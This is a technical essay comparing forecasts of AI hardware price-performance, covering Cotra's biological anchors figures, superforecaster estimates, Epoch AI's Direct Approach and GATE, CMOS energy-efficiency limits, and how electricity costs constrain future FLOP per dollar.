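Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, quotes Cotra's reasons for her forecast. Progress had slowed in recent years, but an older, faster trend had lasted a long time and survived several changes of hardware. She thought it would be wrong to extend the recent trend for several times as long as the older one had lasted. She also expected a one-off gain from specialised chips within five to ten years, and later gains from technologies such as optical computing and three-dimensional circuits. She called her hardware prices the estimates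 "most likely to be knowably mistaken" and trusted them only until about 2040.

Her one-off gain has two parts:

- A factor of about 3 from cheaper communication, meaning the movement of data. Communication made up 70 to 80% of the cost of a GPU, and chips with more localised memory could bring it closer to the cost of arithmetic.
- A factor of about 2 from replacing 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit.

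The factor of 3 is generous. If communication makes up 75% of the cost and falls to the same level as arithmetic, the total only halves. A factor of 3 would require communication to become nine times cheaper. The factor of 2 from 8-bit arithmetic matches the gain NVIDIA achieved with the H100, at least in peak speed.

Together the two parts give a factor of 6, or 0.78 OOM. Spread over five to ten years, that is 0.08 to 0.16 OOM a year, close to the median of 0.10 that Epoch AI later chose for the Direct Approach. The Direct Approach adds this gain to a hardware trend, but Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time already includes it, so multiplying her rate by a separate allowance for specialisation would count the gain twice. Her rate gives a 16-fold gain over ten years, which is a factor of 6 from specialisation multiplied by about 2.7 from everything else. Without specialisation, FLOP per dollar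 would double only about every seven years.

### The 2022 revision and the superforecasters

In 2022 Cotra raised her starting value for 2025 from 4e17 to 3.8e18 and kept the growth rate. Hadshar lists three reasons:

| Reason | Factor |
|---|---|
| She had used NVIDIA's V100 as the reference chip, and the A100 was more powerful | 2 to 3 |
| She had used public rental prices, and large companies pay less | 2 to 3 |
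| Utilisation had risen from a third to about a half | 1.5 |
| Product | 6 to 13.5 |

The revision was a factor of 9.5, near the middle of that range. At a 2.5-year doubling time, it makes the forecast reach each later value about eight years sooner. The starting value therefore mattered as much as any plausible change in the growth rate over the next two decades.

The FLOP per dollar of chips sold in 2025 lies between Cotra's two values. A B200 bought for 37,000 dollars and used for three years at 35% utilisation provides 2.0e18 FLOP per dollar in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1e18 when its share of server and networking costs is included. The original value was too low by a factor of 2.5 to 5, and the revised value is too high by a factor of 2 to 4. With the 50% utilisation that Cotra assumes, the revised value is 1.3 to 2.7 times too high.

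Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, expected slower progress than Cotra did. The tournament asked for the lowest retail price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor. About 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, gave median answers that imply 7e17 FLOP per dollar in 2024 and a doubling time of 4.1 years until 2050. That rate gives a 68-fold gain between 2025 and 2050, compared with 1,000-fold at Cotra's rate.

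The two forecasts measure slightly different things, because the superforecasters' question concerned ordinary processors and gave them no reason to include gains specific to machine learning. They were also more sceptical about new technologies in the long run. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' values for hardware, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090. Slower growth in spending caused more of that delay than slower growth in FLOP per dollar.

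Hadshar also judged that both forecasts of FLOP per dollar were already wrong by 2023, though Cotra's revised value was closer. Hadshar based this on Epoch AI's estimate of the current value, which was above the superforecasters' 90% range of 3.6e17 to 1.5e18. The judgement depends on the choice of chip. The best gaming card of 2023, at 4.2e18 in FP32, is far above the range, but the H100 in the earlier worked example, at 1.1e18, is within it.

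### Hardware progress that responds to research spending

Cotra and the Direct Approach extend a trend through time, so FLOP per dollar improves at the same pace whether or not anyone pays for the research. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI development makes progress depend on research effort instead, and *GATE* adopts his approach. Its measure of hardware efficiency, H, is the FLOP per year that one dollar of hardware performs. Before any limit applies, H grows by a fraction

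g = 0.192 × H^(−0.0769) × R^0.14

each year, where R is the world's annual spending on hardware research in dollars. The negative exponent on H means that improvements become harder to find as chips get better. The small exponent on R means that extra spending brings diminishing returns, since researchers duplicate one another's work and more money doesn't hire proportionally more talent.

With H at 1e18 and R at $100 billion, g is 27.5%, which is again a doubling about every 2.5 years. If H rises tenfold and spending stays the same, g falls to 23%. Doubling research spending to $200 billion at the start raises g only to 30%. To keep g constant, spending has to grow by about 16% a year.

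Davidson found much higher returns. According to *GATE*, he estimated from GPU data for 2006 to 2022 that hardware efficiency grows about 5.2 times as fast as research input in the long run, with a range of 4.3 to 7.1. The exponents above give a ratio of 1.8 (0.14 ÷ 0.0769), because Epoch AI multiplied the exponent by 0.35 to convert the return on researchers' labour into a return on money. Under Davidson's ratio, research input needs to grow by only about 5% a year to sustain the historical trend. This ratio would matter a great deal if AI systems took over much of the research, because research input could then grow far faster than the number of human engineers.

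*GATE* also makes hardware more expensive when buyers expand quickly, an effect missing from the Direct Approach. If buyers add a fraction x of the existing stock of computing power within a year, the default settings multiply its cost by

((2x + 1)^4 − 1) ÷ 8x.

Adding a tenth of the stock raises the average cost by 34%, adding half raises it to 3.75 times its original level, and doubling the stock raises it to 10 times. Rents in 2026 show that the direction of this effect is right, but its size looks excessive, because sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year without buyers paying close to ten times the normal price. The starting value of H is also based on the price of an H100 when companies were already expanding quickly, so it includes some of the premium that the formula adds again.

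### Rebuilding the ceiling in GATE

For the starting value, *GATE* takes an H100 that performs 1e15 FLOP/s and costs 30,000 dollars:

1e15 × 3.15e7 seconds ÷ 30,000 ≈ 1e18 FLOP per year per dollar.

An appendix uses 40,000 dollars and rounds to the same result. Both calculations assume full utilisation.

The ceiling follows a method that Davidson proposed, which starts from the electricity needed for each operation. At one cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 100 kilowatt-hours, or 3.6e8 joules. The most efficient possible chip would perform about 5e15 operations per joule, a limit explained below. The product is

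5e15 × 3.6e8 = 1.8e24 FLOP per dollar,

which *GATE* rounds down to 1e24. Spreading it over ten years of use gives a ceiling of 1e23 FLOP per year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting value.

The two ends of that comparison use different number formats. The H100's 1e15 FLOP/s is a 16-bit speed, while 5e15 operations per joule is a 4-bit limit. *GATE* also gives the 16-bit limit, 3e14, but does not use it. With that number the ceiling becomes

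3e14 × 3.6e8 ÷ 10 ≈ 1e22 FLOP per year per dollar,

and the room for growth shrinks from 100,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Correcting the starting value instead gives the same answer. A B300 performs 1.35e16 4-bit operations per second and costs about 43,000 dollars, so it provides 1e19 operations per year per dollar, a ten-thousandth of the printed ceiling.

The correction has little effect in the near term. *GATE* multiplies the growth rate by the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude:

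actual growth = g × (log ceiling − log H) ÷ (log ceiling − log starting value).

The following table shows the gain since 2025 if g stays at 27.5%.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1e23 | Ceiling of 1e22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 16 | 12 | 11 |
| 2050 | 970 | 180 | 130 |
| 2075 | 940,000 | 3,100 | 1,300 |

The existence of a ceiling matters more than its height, because this formula slows growth from the first year, whereas the Direct Approach's hard cap has no effect until a run reaches it. Users of *GATE* can set the ceiling anywhere from 1e21 to 1e25, which includes the corrected value, but the default is the inconsistent one.

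The assumption of ten years of use also conflicts with another *GATE* default, that 30% of computing hardware wears out or becomes obsolete each year. At that rate, a dollar's worth of hardware lasts the equivalent of 3.3 years, so a dollar spent at the ceiling would buy 3.3e23 operations in total, a third of the 1e24 used to derive the ceiling.

### The energy limit of ordinary chips

The figure of 5e15 comes from Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. CMOS is the standard way of building digital chips, in which transistors store and switch small electric charges. Ho and colleagues add up the two main uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them:

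energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

Capacitance is the charge a wire stores per volt. Each input has a wide range, and the midpoints below are geometric means.

| Input | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3e-20 to 1e-18 | 1.7e-19 |
| Switches, and wires charged, per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
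| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2e-11 to 2e-10 | 6.3e-11 |
| Length of each wire (nanometres) | 12.5 to 190 | 49 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.24 |

Landauer's principle, a law of thermodynamics, sets the lowest possible energy per switch, because erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3e-21 joules of heat. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times as much to hold its state reliably.

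Ho and colleagues base their estimate of the number of switches on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. It has about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch in a typical cycle. Real chips need far more transistors per operation. The H100 has about 148,000 for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is ten times as many as a bare 16-bit multiplier would need. The upper end of the range allows for this overhead. Specialisation affects this part of the calculation because a more specialised chip uses fewer switches for control.

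Wires are harder to improve than transistors. Their capacitance per metre did not fall between 2007 and 2022, so the low end of that range assumes a tenfold improvement that the industry has not begun to make. The estimates of wire length assume that wires shrink along with transistors. Lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy because energy use scales with the square of the voltage, but transistors become unreliable below about 0.1 volts.

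With the inputs at their midpoints, switching uses 5.2e-17 joules per operation and the wires use 5.5e-17, which gives 9.3e15 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues drew the inputs at random many times and obtained a geometric mean of 4.7e15. This mean is lower because when the two energies differ, the larger one mostly determines the total. One standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 5 in either direction, so the limit could easily be 1e15 or 2e16.

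To convert the limit to 16 bits, they apply the square rule for multipliers and divide by 16, which gives 2.9e14 operations per joule. An H100 reaches 1.4e12 at full speed, so 16-bit efficiency could improve about 207-fold before reaching this limit. However, the square rule overstates how fast the energy spent on moving numbers grows with the number of bits. If all energy use grew only in proportion to the bits, the 16-bit limit would be four times higher, leaving room for a more than 800-fold improvement.

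Little of that room has been used since 2022. A B300 draws 1,400 watts, twice as much as an H100, and performs 1.6e12 16-bit operations per joule, only 14% more. At 4 bits it performs 9.6e12 operations per joule, about 490 times below the limit. NVIDIA's progress in energy efficiency from 2022 to 2025 came almost entirely from shorter number formats.

### All the limits in one unit

The next table converts each limit into FLOP per dollar over a chip's life.

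| Forecast | Starting value | Limit | Room for growth | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 plateau, H100 at 30,000 dollars | 2e17 | 3e17 to 3e18 | 1.5 to 15 | transistor size, three years of use |
| Direct Approach | 4e17 | 2e21 to 2e22 | 5,000 to 50,000 | FP32 plateau × 250, 12 years of use, 5,000-dollar chip |
| Cotra, 2020 | 4e17 | 1e24 | 2.5 million | expected new technologies |
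| Cotra, 2022 | 3.8e18 | 1e24 | 260,000 | the same |
| *GATE*, as printed | 1e19 | 1e24 | 100,000 | 4-bit energy limit, electricity at one cent |
| *GATE*, 16-bit throughout | 1e19 | 1e23 | 10,000 | 16-bit energy limit, electricity at one cent |
| 16-bit energy limit at today's electricity price | – | 1e22 | – | electricity at ten cents |

*GATE*'s starting value of 1e19 FLOP per dollar looks high because it is based on ten years of use at full speed. With three years of use at 35% utilisation, it would be 1.1e18, the same as in the worked example for the H100.

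The Direct Approach's limit is the plateau speed of 1e14 to 1e15 FLOP/s, multiplied by 250 and by 12 years (3.8e8 seconds), then divided by 5,000 dollars. It nearly matches the last row, but only by coincidence, since Epoch AI's equations for the Direct Approach don't include energy and the last row doesn't include the price of a chip.

Ordinary chips doing 16-bit arithmetic would not reach Cotra's limit in practice, because even if the chips were free, electricity would have to cost a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Some of the technologies she hoped for could exceed the limit that Ho and colleagues calculate for ordinary chips, because their calculation leaves out optical connections, analogue circuits, designs that compute inside the memory, and reversible computing, which recovers most of the energy in a switched transistor instead of losing it as heat. Her limit therefore depends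 on a change of technology, whereas the other limits in the table describe improved versions of current chips.

### Why a multiplier and an energy limit disagree

The 250-fold cap applies only to specialisation, on top of the gains from smaller transistors, whereas the 207-fold energy limit covers all sources of improvement together, including smaller transistors, simpler circuits and lower voltage. In the Direct Approach, a chip at the plateau with the full 250-fold gain performs 2.5e16 to 2.5e17 FLOP/s. It would draw 18 to 180 kilowatts at the efficiency of an H100, or 86 to 860 watts at the 16-bit energy limit. The model's final chip is therefore physically possible in a package like today's, but only if its energy efficiency comes close to the limit.

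The energy efficiency of GPUs has so far improved too slowly to match the growth in chip speed in the Direct Approach's median run. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for FP32 efficiency, or 29% a year, while chip speed in that run grows by 63% a year. If both trends continued, each chip would use about 26% more power every year, while its price stayed at 5,000 dollars.

We can estimate when the electricity bill would become important by adding it to the median run:

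FLOP per dollar of total cost = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ FLOP per chip dollar + 1 ÷ FLOP per electricity dollar).

The calculation below starts with an H100 that draws 700 watts at 35% utilisation. It holds the price of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour and assumes that efficiency doubles every 2.7 years until it has risen 207-fold, in 2044.

| Year | FLOP per chip dollar | FLOP per electricity dollar | FLOP per dollar of both | Electricity's share of cost |
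|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4.0e17 | 1.8e19 | 3.9e17 | 2% |
| 2030 | 1.2e19 | 1.1e20 | 1.1e19 | 10% |
| 2034 | 1.3e20 | 3.0e20 | 9.1e19 | 30% |
| 2046 | 2.2e21 | 3.7e21 | 1.4e21 | 37% |
| 2047 | 7.6e21 | 3.7e21 | 2.5e21 | 67% |

Electricity's real share of the budget would be higher, as Cottier and colleagues' 9% suggests, because the calculation leaves out cooling and the rest of the server. On these figures, electricity reduces the Direct Approach's result by less than a tenth before about 2030. By 2034 it would take almost a third of the budget, a decade before either efficiency or specialisation reaches its limit, so the first constraint in this run is how quickly chips become more efficient.

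The price of electricity matters as much as physical limits do. At the one cent per kilowatt-hour that *GATE* assumes, electricity's share in 2047 would be 17% instead of 67%. *GATE* gives no reason to expect a tenfold fall in the price, and Ho and colleagues observe that energy has not become cheaper nearly as fast as hardware has.

If power did become that cheap, the purchase price of chips would become the limit. A 700-watt chip running at the 4-bit energy limit for ten years would perform 1.0e27 operations and use about 610 dollars of electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. To reach the ceiling in *GATE* of 1e24 FLOP per dollar, the chip could cost no more than about 420 dollars. At an H100's price of 30,000 dollars, it would provide 3.4e22 FLOP per dollar, a thirtieth of that ceiling, and only 2.1e21 in 16-bit arithmetic.

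A very energy-efficient chip may be expensive for its performance. Lower voltages save energy but leave less current to switch the transistors, so each one switches more slowly and the chip needs more silicon for the same performance. *GATE* acknowledges that the highest FLOP per joule and the lowest energy price, each found separately, may not combine into an achievable FLOP per dollar. Its range of two orders of magnitude on either side of the default allows for this problem, but the problem can only lower the true limit.
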